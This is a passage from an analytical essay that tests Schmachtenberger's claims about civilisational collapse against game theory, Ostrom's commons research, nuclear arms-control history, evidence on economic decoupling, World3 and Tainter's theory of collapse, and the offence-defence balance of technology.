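| Falls to a half after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150 and so on | 90% | 79% | 74% | 0% |
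| Halves every 50 years | 90% | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Schmachtenberger expects the risk to rise because people's decisions are becoming more powerful but no wiser. His argument doesn't depend on that rise, since even a constant risk makes collapse certain eventually. His critics have to show that the risk can keep falling fast enough. The long-run chance of survival would be 86 per cent if the risk halved every 50 years, but 56 per cent if it halved every 200.

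Certain collapse may also be far off. With the slowly falling risk in the third row, civilisation is certain to collapse eventually but has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Natural hazards would eventually destroy even a perfectly cooperative civilisation if it never improved its defences. To single out rivalry, Schmachtenberger has to show that it would bring collapse much sooner because rivals cannot keep lowering the risk.

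### When rivals can hold back

The example of the ten firms sharing a lake shows when rivals can restrain themselves. Each firm saves 3 by polluting, and each polluter costs every firm 1. In a single round, each firm does better by polluting, whatever the others do. Suppose instead that the firms meet every year, can see who pollutes, and agree to keep the lake clean. If any firm breaks the agreement, all of them will pollute from then on.

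Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.9, a loss next year matters 90 per cent as much as the same loss now. A firm that keeps the agreement gets 0 every year. A firm that cheats gets 2 in the first year and −7 in every later year, which it values at:

2 − 7δ − 7δ² − 7δ³ − … = 2 − 7δ/(1 − δ)

Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less. That requires 7δ ≥ 2(1 − δ), or:

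δ ≥ 2/9

Even firms that care less than a quarter as much about next year as about this one would therefore keep the lake clean. The threat is believable because once the others pollute, each firm does better by polluting too. A single year of retaliation is enough if δ is at least 2/7, so one mistake need not ruin the lake permanently.

Economists call the general version of this result the folk theorem. It shows that restraint is possible, but not that it will happen. An outcome in which every firm pollutes forever is also stable, however patient the firms are, so they still have to agree to restrain themselves and trust one another to keep the agreement.

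The result also depends on firms catching cheats. If they catch a cheat with probability *q*, δ must be at least 2/(2 + 7*q*). That minimum is 0.74 when *q* is 1 in 10 and rises to 0.97 when *q* is 1 in 100, where only very patient firms would hold back.

Restraint breaks down completely if the game has a known end. In the final year nobody can punish a cheat later, so every firm pollutes. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back the year before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first year. A harm that victims cannot survive or reverse has a similar effect. If a country could destroy all its rival's weapons in one surprise attack, the rival could not retaliate, and the attacker's patience would make no difference.

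The model supports Schmachtenberger most clearly when rivals care only about being ahead. A firm that cheats finishes the first year 3 ahead of the others. When they retaliate, everyone pollutes and does equally badly, so the cheat keeps its lead, and no value of δ prevents cheating. Real companies and governments care about both their position and their own welfare, so how far they can restrain themselves depends partly on which matters more to them.

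### Incentives, races and selection

Jonah Wilberg, who writes about the metacrisis, thinks that discussions of multipolar traps often run several mechanisms together. Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, looked at the 14 examples in Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* and concluded, "There is no common dynamic". He found three dynamics that can occur separately or together, which his essay *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* defines:

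- Perverse incentives reward people for harming everyone's long-term interests.
- Races force competitors to pursue a narrow goal or fall behind.
- Evolutionary selection eliminates those who fail to compete, so harmful behaviour spreads.

The distinction matters in the lake example. Suppose a regulator fines each polluter 2.5. A firm that pollutes alone now ends the year with 3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it would have done better to stay clean. But its pollution costs each of the other firms 1, so it still finishes 0.5 ahead of them. The fine has removed the incentive to pollute but not the competitive advantage. If the firms are fighting to survive, polluters could still drive out the others unless the fine exceeded 3.

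Selection can also be slow enough for people to interrupt it. If polluters start with 1 per cent of a market and grow 3 per cent a year faster than clean firms, they take about 155 years to reach half the market. If they grow 50 per cent a year faster, they take about 11. A legislature could easily respond in the first case but might struggle in the second.

Wilberg later moved partway back towards a single explanation. In *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, he argues that one evolutionary model fits Alexander's core examples, such as companies that cut wages to undercut their competitors. In this model, players meet at random, cheaters do better, and the more successful players multiply. Cooperators therefore dwindle towards zero unless the whole population cooperates from the start.

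He still doubted that any single model could fit all the examples. He also agreed with a reader that players can escape the decline if they remember past encounters or deal mainly with their neighbours. Both changes help cooperators avoid being exploited. A general proof that rivalry ends in collapse would have to rule out such escapes for incentives, races and selection alike, and Schmachtenberger has not given one.

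### Ostrom's evidence from shared resources

Real communities have found some of these escapes. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders sharing a pasture would ruin it because they were caught in the same kind of trap as the firms on the lake. He thought the remedy had to be private ownership or government control. Elinor Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that managed shared resources without either.

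In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Anyone could count the cows, and the official who fined a cheat kept half the fine. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers drew lots for the fishing sites each September and moved along one site every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. A fisher who went to someone else's site would usually find its rightful holder there, so monitoring took almost no effort.

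Ostrom also studied failures, including other Turkish fisheries where too many boats competed and the fishers could not agree on rules. From the comparison she drew eight features of institutions that last:

- clear limits on who may use the resource
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for users in changing the rules
- monitoring
- penalties that start small and grow
- cheap ways to settle disputes
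- a government that lets users organise
- for large systems, small groups nested within bigger ones

Several of these correspond to conditions in the repeated game. Monitoring raises the chance of catching a cheat, and small initial penalties prevent one mistake from destroying cooperation. In 2010, Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found that most of the evidence supported her principles.

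Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested these ideas in the laboratory in 1992. Groups of eight students could put money into a shared resource that paid each of them less the more they all used it. In the version with the larger stakes, the groups earned these shares of the best possible return:

| What the students could do | Share of the best return | After paying for fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine one another | 21% | 21% |
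| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine one another without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then use a system of fines they had chosen | 93% | 90% |

Students who could talk but had no way to enforce promises earned more than three times as much as those who couldn't talk. Fines worked badly without discussion because students spent so much on punishing one another. These results count against the idea that cooperation always needs a ruler. But the experimenters collected the fines, so no student could refuse to pay, whereas a powerful state can.

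Another experiment, run by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in 2008, more closely resembles a single catastrophe. Players in groups of six received €40 each. Each group had to put €120 into a common account over ten rounds, and players could see what the others contributed. If a group fell short, its members had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything they had kept. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. When the chance of loss was 10 per cent, none of the ten did, though in that case it was more profitable not to contribute.

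With a 90 per cent risk, paying a fair share left a player €20, while contributing nothing left €4 on average if the group fell short. Success was so clearly in everyone's interest, yet half the groups failed. These groups had only one chance, whereas a village that overgrazes can learn from a bad year.

### Scale and enforcement

In a conversation with Schmachtenberger on The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt raised Ostrom's work, taxes on pollution and limits on money in politics. Schmachtenberger called it "formally impossible" for such measures to solve the problem while rivalry continued. One reason he gave was that people in a large society can hide cheating that a small tribe would notice.

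In the repeated game, the number of firms alone makes little difference. If 100 firms share the lake and one polluter still does 10 units of damage in total, each firm has to give next year a weight of at least 0.29, compared with 0.22 for ten firms. But this assumes that all 100 can still see who cheats and will all retaliate. Schmachtenberger's point is about visibility, which varies between technologies. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but it is hard to tell from outside what a small biology laboratory is making.

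His other reply was about enforcement. He told Hagens that a national park keeps its trees because loggers who cut them down go to jail, but that nobody can police states this way. If the United Nations ordered a nuclear power to disarm, he told Rutt, that country could refuse, and the UN could hardly invade. Economic penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, especially when the offender makes goods they depend on.

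Schmachtenberger doubts that police will always be enough, even within a country. Someone could defy any government with an engineered virus set to escape if they were arrested. And companies that profit from harm can usually spend more on changing a law than its supporters can on defending it.

Rutt suggested that countries with a carbon tax could charge a matching tariff on goods from countries without one, which would need no world government. Schmachtenberger answered that countries such as Brazil or Russia would keep buying untaxed Chinese goods, so countries with the tax would fall behind and their voters would demand its repeal. The strength of this objection depends on which countries join. A tariff by one small importer would change little, but one covering most of a producer's export market might make it unprofitable to go without a carbon tax. The European Union has since adopted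 a charge of this kind on goods such as steel and cement.

Hagens objected that governments also fail at home, where they do have police. Germany had returned to coal during its energy crisis, and Brazil was still clearing rainforest to grow soya. Schmachtenberger blamed the pressure to keep up with other countries. That is probably part of the reason, but a Brazilian farmer who clears land for profit would have much the same motive if Brazil had no rivals. Wilberg's distinction is useful here because the farmer has a perverse incentive but is not necessarily in a race.

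### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons are a good test of the argument about enforcement, because nobody can compel the states that have them. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. By January 2026 the number had fallen by more than 80 per cent, to an estimated 12,187 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)).

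The United States and the Soviet Union began these cuts while they were still enemies. Under a 1987 treaty, they destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. Either side could have resumed building if it had caught the other cheating. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Like the lake agreement, these treaties relied on each side being able to see cheating and respond to it.

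The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lacked those conditions and failed badly. It banned germ weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which included the anthrax plant at Sverdlovsk. Western governments understood the programme's scale only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

States have also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

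Fewer warheads do not mean proportionally less risk, however. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 4,012 warheads are deployed, and SIPRI puts the number on high alert at 2,100 to 2,200. Even a fraction of these could kill many millions of people. Several close calls also had nothing to do with the size of the arsenals:

- In 1979 a training program made American warning computers display a large Soviet attack.
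- In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.
- In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin opened the case he would have used to order a nuclear strike.

The British research institute Chatham House counted 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. Nobody knows how likely each was to lead to nuclear war. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance that at least one would lead to war was about 12 per cent. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, it was about 75 per cent.

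No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but this does not settle the question either. If the risk of nuclear war were a steady 3.6 per cent a year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of avoiding it for that long. The record is therefore compatible with a fairly high risk, and it cannot show whether the risk has fallen. It also concerns nuclear war, which would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

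The number of usable nuclear weapons is rising again. SIPRI reports that the world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. Military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, to 9,745. This was the ninth yearly increase in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

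New START expired in February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep the old limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the two countries still had no nuclear arms control treaty, and a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

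According to an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such a statement could lead to negotiations, but it does not limit any weapons.

Schmachtenberger expected this kind of difficulty. In the conversation that the Center for Humane Technology summarises, he argued that mutual deterrence and institutions such as the UN suited a world with two superpowers, but not one with many nuclear states and terrorists who might obtain other weapons of mass destruction. Arithmetic supports his point about the number of rivals. Two countries can both accept equal arsenals, but if the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on matching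 the United States, both could be satisfied only if China had none.

The cuts after 1986 show that rivals can give up most of a dangerous arsenal without a world government to force them, but not that they can keep lowering the risk, and the recent increases make that harder to assume. Even partial success could delay collapse considerably. If people reduced the total existential risk from 0.2 to 0.05 per cent a year and never improved on that, collapse would still be certain eventually, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years would rise from 14 to 61 per cent.

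## Whether economic growth must destroy what it depends on

A world without rivalry could still ruin itself by degrading its soils, forests and climate. Schmachtenberger treats this consumption of the substrate as a separate cause of existential risk. The claim that any growth must damage the substrate is stronger than the claim that today's growth does.

In *Reality Check*, the Civilization Research Institute argues that continual growth is never a good thing in nature and writes, "Continual growth always leads to death." But unlike an animal, which grows by adding flesh, an economy grows by adding value, and a haircut adds value while using hardly any material.

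### Growth and resource use

A country's resource use equals its output multiplied by its resource intensity, the amount of resources it uses per unit of output. If output grows 3 per cent a year and intensity falls 2 per cent a year, resource use still rises by about 0.9 per cent a year (1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094).

| Yearly fall in intensity | Yearly change in resource use, with 3% growth | Use after 50 years (today = 100) |
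|---|---|---|
| 0% | +3% | 438 |
| 2% | +0.9% | 160 |
| 2.9% | About 0% | About 100 |
| 5% | −2.2% | 34 |

Economists call it relative decoupling when resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling when resource use falls while output grows. If output grows by 3 per cent a year, absolute decoupling requires resource use per unit of output to fall by more than 2.9 per cent a year.

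Growth is only part of the problem, because damage depends on how much people use. A farming region whose economy stopped growing could keep pumping the same amount of water from its aquifer until the aquifer ran dry.

### When efficiency backfires

Greater efficiency lowers intensity, but the rebound effect can cancel part or all of the saving. The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 per cent.

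Suppose engineers double the efficiency of a machine and energy is its only running cost. Each job now costs half as much, so people want 2^*e* times as many jobs done. Each job needs half the energy, so total energy use is multiplied by:

2^*e* × ½ = 2^(*e* − 1)

Energy use falls if the elasticity *e* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1, which is the Jevons paradox. For example, energy use falls to 71 per cent of its old level if *e* is 0.5 and rises to 141 per cent if *e* is 1.5.

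Energy is rarely the only cost, which weakens the effect. If energy makes up half the cost of a job, doubling efficiency lowers the price by only a quarter. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, energy use would then fall to about 77 per cent of its previous level.

The evidence is less one-sided than the institute's account of the paradox. In 2021, Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed studies of whole economies and concluded that rebounds may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. That loss is serious, but some saving usually remains.

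Lighting is one of the better examples for the institute. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found that the cost of light in Britain fell to less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 level by 2000, while use per person rose 6,500-fold. Those figures alone imply an elasticity of about 1.1. But incomes also rose 15-fold, and richer people would have bought more light anyway, so the true elasticity was probably lower.

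### Planetary boundaries

The best-known assessment of damage to nature uses planetary boundaries, which are estimated safe limits for nine processes that keep the Earth stable. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research checks them every year, and its *Planetary Health Check 2026* found that people have crossed seven of the nine and gone further past each of the seven than ever before. Only the ozone layer and global air pollution by fine particles improved over the past decade.

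PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2025* gives figures for each boundary, including these:

| Measure | Boundary | High risk begins at | 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| Remaining share of original forest | 75% | 54% | 59% |
| Share of natural plant growth that people take | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 |
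| Mined phosphorus spread on cropland (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
| Ozone layer (Dobson units; higher is safer) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 |

These figures strongly support the claim that the present economy is damaging what it depends on, but they do not show that collapse is close. PIK distinguishes a boundary, beyond which risk increases, from a tipping point, at which a small change sets off a large and often irreversible one. Farmers have gone far past the nitrogen boundary, yet harvests have continued to grow.

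Researchers also have to choose where to set the boundaries. In 2025, ocean acidification became the seventh to be breached, at 2.84 on a scale where lower is worse. PIK had just raised that boundary to 2.86 after revising its estimate of pre-industrial conditions.

The ozone layer's recovery shows that economic growth does not have to do harm. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026*, an online companion to the assessment, credits the recovery to the worldwide ban on the chemicals that were destroying the layer. The world economy has more than doubled since countries agreed to limit those chemicals in 1987.

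Material use has followed the more usual pattern of growing, but more slowly than the economy. According to the UN's International Resource Panel, people extracted about 30 billion tonnes of fuels, ores, minerals and crops in 1970 and about 107 billion in 2024. The world economy grew roughly fivefold over the same period, so materials per unit of output fell by about 30 per cent while the total more than tripled.

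### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome. Their computer model, World3, calculates how population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution affect one another over time. In the standard run, industry uses up the easily reached resources and has to spend a growing share of its capital on extracting the rest. Too little remains for investment, so industrial output falls, followed by food production and population. When the team doubled the supply of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

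The Civilization Research Institute says that *The Limits to Growth* predicted a collapse around 2064 and that later data have largely confirmed its predictions. *The Limits to Growth*, however, presents its model runs as scenarios, including one in which people limit population and industrial capital early enough to avoid collapse.

Later comparisons support the institute only in part. In 2008, Graham Turner found that 30 years of data matched the standard run well. In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios with newer data. The two that fitted best were the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one that assumes very rapid technological progress, which ends in a much milder decline. The scenarios hardly differ before about 2020, so a good match up to then cannot show which path the world is on. In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3 to fit recent data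 and still got a collapse, with most peaks higher and a few years later.

World3 helps explain why growth can overshoot a limit. If pollution takes decades to cause harm, the economy keeps expanding long after pollution has passed a safe level. But the model cannot show where the real limits are, because its builders had to assume them. It also treats all non-renewable resources as a single stock, although people can often replace a scarce metal with a common one. Critics at the University of Sussex showed in 1973 that adding small yearly improvements in resource supply and pollution control could postpone the model's collapse indefinitely. Nobody has shown that such improvements can continue forever, so both the collapse and its postponement depend on assumptions about technology.

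### Countries that grew while cutting emissions

Britain has roughly halved its greenhouse gas emissions since 1990, while its economy has grown by about 80 per cent. Part of the fall came from importing goods it used to make, so researchers also count the emissions that a country's imports cause abroad. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel did this in 2023 and found that 11 rich countries still achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019, meaning that their emissions fell while their economies grew.

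Many more countries are now cutting emissions while their economies grow, by the simpler measure of emissions produced at home. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, counted 35 in 2025, about twice as many as a decade earlier. Its latest assessment, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), reports that such countries exist on every continent. Absolute decoupling is therefore possible for carbon dioxide, so growth need not always increase every kind of damage.

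Vogel and Hickel calculated that the 11 countries, at their recent rates, would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 per cent. They judged that the countries would have to decouple about ten times faster to keep to a fair share of the carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming. That conclusion depends partly on their view that a fair share means an equal share for every person in the world.

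That dispute does not affect the global figures. The Global Carbon Project expects total carbon dioxide emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026 and estimates that another 150 billion would use up the budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C. To stay within that budget, emissions falling in a straight line from now on would have to reach zero in about seven years. The budget for 2°C is roughly 1,000 billion tonnes, which would allow about 46 years. Over the past decade, total emissions rose by an average of 0.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 per cent in the decade before. Because emissions were still rising, this was only relative decoupling.

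### Renewables and fossil fuels

The institute's *Reality Check* (January 2025) argues that renewables, nuclear power, divestment and climate agreements together have made only a "negligible dent" in the yearly increase in fossil fuel use. Its endnotes cite data showing that fossil fuels supplied 81.5 per cent of the world's energy in 2023, down from about 81.9 per cent in 2022. *Reality Check* also warns that reports of success often cover only electricity, which makes up about a fifth of final energy use.

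Renewables overtook coal as the biggest source of electricity in 2025, according to figures from the think tank Ember (Lempriere, 2026, *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*). Low-carbon sources met all the growth in demand that year, and fossil generation fell (Creamer, 2026, *Fossil generation ‘substituted’ by renewables in 2025 amid electricity tipping point*). Renewables therefore replaced some fossil power, which counts against the institute's view that they merely add to it.

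The institute's warning about electricity still matters. Clean electricity met only about 40 per cent of the growth in total energy demand in 2025, according to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026). Fossil fuels met much of the rest.

The most direct test is to compare the growth in fossil emissions with what it would have been without clean technology. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. That share is far from negligible, so the institute's statement is no longer true of the increase in fossil fuel use, though total use remains enormous.

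The 2026 figures could make this progress look greater than it is. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 per cent, with a range from −1.5 to +0.6 per cent. Oil accounts for most of the fall, because conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted supplies. But peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia have pushed total emissions to a record. A lasting decline requires clean energy to grow faster than energy demand, including new demand from AI data centres.

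Rivalry between countries may be helping to reduce environmental damage. China accounts for about half of the emissions avoided through renewables and electric vehicles, according to the Global Carbon Project. Its government backed these industries partly to dominate export markets and rely less on imported oil. Competition can therefore reduce damage when the cleaner product is also the more competitive one.

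### Why materials and land are harder

Carbon dioxide is a waste product. A household that switches from coal to solar power gets the same light, so carbon intensity can in principle fall almost to zero. Solar panels and batteries have also become cheap enough to compete without much sacrifice from buyers.

Materials are often part of the product itself, so builders can use less concrete in a house but cannot build it without materials. Recycling cannot supply all the material needed while the world keeps adding buildings, because the concrete and steel in new buildings will not become scrap for decades. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found many cases of relative decoupling, in which resource use or emissions grew more slowly than the economy, but few in which they fell for long as the economy grew.

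Food production has similar limits, since crops need space and nutrients. Farmers harvest more than three times as much grain as in 1961 from only slightly more land. This decoupling of food from land spared some forests, but it relied partly on using about nine times as much nitrogen fertiliser, which pollutes rivers and creates dead zones at sea.

Renewable energy also requires mining, and the Civilization Research Institute is right to count the damage this does. But it exaggerates when it says a renewable plant takes years or even decades to generate as much energy as was used to build it. A modern solar panel typically does so in about a year and lasts for 25 years or more.

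### Growth that never ends

The best argument that growth must eventually do harm is that the amount of material used per unit of output cannot fall forever. Suppose people could cut it to a tenth of today's level, but no further. At 3 per cent growth, output would be ten times larger after about 78 years. Material use would then be back at its present level and would rise 3 per cent a year from then on.

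Energy use has an even firmer limit. If it grew 2.3 per cent a year, it would increase about tenfold each century. After roughly 380 years, people would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, even without burning fossil fuels. The physicist Tom Murphy uses this kind of calculation to argue that growth in energy use has to stop within a few centuries. This matters especially if Hagens is right that the economy depends on surplus energy.

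These calculations rule out endless growth in the use of physical resources. They do not show that all growth in the next century must be destructive, or that people could not stop increasing their energy use before it became dangerous. Economic value might keep growing after resource use levelled off, but Schmachtenberger's point about people's limited hours is a reason to doubt it.

*Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries* (Bertolami and Elísio, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which exponential growth in a harmful driver causes exponential growth in the pressure on planetary boundaries. Economic growth is one of the drivers it lists. The model does not prove the stronger claim, because it holds constant the pressure that each unit of a driver causes. This amounts to assuming that intensity in the table above never falls, which rules out decoupling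 from the start.

### Collapse in the past

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed a general explanation for why civilisations fail. He defined collapse as a rapid loss of social complexity, such as specialised jobs, officials and armies. Societies add complexity to solve problems, but they tend to adopt the best solutions first. If each new layer of government takes 10 units of resources and the first brings benefits worth 30, later layers may bring only 15 and then 8. Added complexity eventually takes more resources than it returns, and a drought or invasion can then cause a collapse.

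Tainter's main example was Rome. Early conquests paid for themselves, and after seizing the treasure of Macedonia in 167 BC, Rome stopped taxing its citizens in Italy. Later emperors had to pay to defend long frontiers out of each year's harvest. They raised taxes and reduced the silver in the coins until almost none was left, and Tainter thought the burden drove peasants off the land.

Tainter's theory differs from Schmachtenberger's, although both predict that solutions will create new problems. Tainter doubted that running out of resources could explain a collapse by itself, because coping with scarcity is one of the things complex societies do. His view of rivalry was closer to Schmachtenberger's. He argued that competing states cannot safely simplify alone, since a neighbour would take them over, so a modern collapse would be global.

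Critics dispute both the facts and the pattern. The historian Peter Heather points to archaeological evidence that farming was thriving in much of the fourth-century Roman Empire, and blames stronger enemies for its fall in the west. The eastern half faced many of the same costs but survived until 1453. It lost its richest provinces in the seventh century and greatly simplified its government and army. Tainter later studied its recovery. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, who edited *Questioning Collapse* (2010), argue that many supposed collapses were transformations. For example, Maya cities emptied, but millions of people still speak Mayan languages.

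Looking only at failures also makes collapse seem more inevitable than it was. Marten Scheffer and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2023 by analysing how long hundreds of premodern states lasted. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. This gives some support to the idea that states become fragile with age, but a state can end through conquest or a change of rulers while its farms and cities survive.

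Some societies have also restored natural resources they had depleted. In 17th-century Japan, a building boom stripped many of the forests. The historian Conrad Totman describes how rulers restricted logging, and how villagers and officials later planted trees on a large scale. The forests recovered, so a complex society does not have to consume what it depends on. Japan was at peace and had little contact with foreign rivals at the time, which may have made restraint easier.

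## Whether stronger technology favours harm over protection

Stronger technology can prevent and repair damage as well as cause it. If both powers grew at the same pace, damage would never overwhelm the world's capacity to absorb it. Schmachtenberger therefore has to explain why the power to cause damage would grow faster if he is to count exponential technology as a cause of catastrophe. He gave three reasons on The Jim Rutt Show: breaking things is easier than building them, small groups are gaining powers that no government can deter them from using, and checking an invention for side effects is much harder than inventing it.

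All three concern the offence-defence balance, which is how costly it is to cause a harm compared with preventing it.

### Breaking and building

Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, never falls in an isolated system. A pack of 52 cards illustrates why. The cards can lie in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, and hardly any of them look sorted, so shuffling ruins a sorted order but almost never restores it. There are likewise far more ways to arrange bricks as a heap than as a house.

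The law explains why a random blow is more likely to damage a house than improve it, but it does not explain why attackers should beat defenders. The Earth is not an isolated system, because sunlight constantly supplies energy that plants use to grow and people use to rebuild.

Attackers also often have to build something that the defender only has to break. A virus, for example, is an intricate structure that soap can destroy. Encryption favours the defender even more strongly. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it while adding almost no work for its owner. Thieves therefore usually have to find a flaw in the software or trick someone into letting them in.

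Schmachtenberger's point is stronger for systems with many essential parts. Suppose a power grid fails if any of its 100 parts fails, and each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year. The grid then has about a 10 per cent chance of failing. Giving every part an independent backup would cut that to about 1 in 10,000. But a saboteur can attack a part and its backup together, so backups protect much better against accidents than against sabotage.

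### Small groups that nobody can deter

Deterrence works on people who expect to be caught and care what happens to them afterwards. Someone who plans to die, or whom nobody can identify, has little to fear from it. The number of successful attacks to expect each year is roughly:

*n* × *a* × *s*

Here *n* is the number of people able to attack, *a* the chance that each of them tries in a given year, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. If 10,000 people had the ability, each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying each year, and half of the attempts succeeded, there would be one successful attack every 20 years on average. If cheaper tools gave a million people the ability, there would be five a year.

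Defenders would have to cut *s* from 1 in 2 to 1 in 200 to return to one attack every 20 years. They could do that without deterring anyone, because a vaccine works equally well whether a fanatic or an army releases the virus.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen defines a "recipe for ruin" as a cheap, simple method that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects people to find one eventually if science continues under present institutions, but he admits that this is largely an intuition, and that physicists and chemists tend to share it more than economists do. The worst kind would be a "dominant" recipe, which no defence could stop, so the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to it, as with the black balls in Bostrom's urn.

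Nielsen also gives the main evidence against the view that stronger technology favours harm. Over the past four centuries, individuals have gained enormous power to do harm, yet most people have become much safer. He credits better institutions, stronger social norms and greater cooperation.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok has similarly argued that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, pointing out that the rate of deaths in conflict has no long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that conflict deaths do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for instance, have killed nobody in war since 1945, although a nuclear attack is very hard to stop. A long safe record is also little evidence about a weapon that nobody has yet invented.

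### Why safety is hard to prove

When Schmachtenberger compares invention with safety analysis, he borrows from computer science the idea of measuring how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, *n*. The work is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². Going from 20 items to 40 multiplies the work by four if it grows as *n*², but by about a million if it grows as 2ⁿ.

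NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though this is unproven.

Schmachtenberger gave Rutt neither a formal definition of the problem nor a proof. A proof would have to show that a known hard problem can be turned into the problem of finding an invention's side effects, and it would cover only the hardest cases. For example, finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard, but companies plan good routes every day.

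The argument is easier to defend without computer science. An inventor has to show that a product does one thing, usually in conditions the inventor chose, while a safety analyst has to consider harm to anyone, over decades, in combination with everything else people use. The analyst can prove a product dangerous with one harmful case but can't prove it safe with any number of harmless ones. If a drug kills 1 patient in 10,000, the chance that it kills nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients is about 74 per cent.

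People can still manage a risk they have not fully analysed if they notice the harm early and can stop it. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Several crashed, and the market worked because the danger was obvious to passengers. Sales of the Comet never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer jets.

It works less well when harm is slow or falls on strangers. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons. These were safer in the kitchen, but scientists took decades to discover that they damaged the ozone layer.

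### The side effects of fertiliser

The Consilience Project makes artificial fertiliser the main case study of *Development in Progress*. In 1909 Fritz Haber found a way to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had made the process work on an industrial scale. Farmers could then feed crops without relying on manure or natural deposits. The article estimates that almost two-fifths of the people alive today would not exist without artificial fertiliser.

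Crops do not absorb all the fertiliser that farmers spread, and rain washes some of the rest into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, they use up the oxygen in the water and leave dead zones. Nitrate also gets into drinking water, and ammonia from the fields forms fine particles that damage people's lungs. The supply chain for synthetic nitrogen produces about 2 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions.

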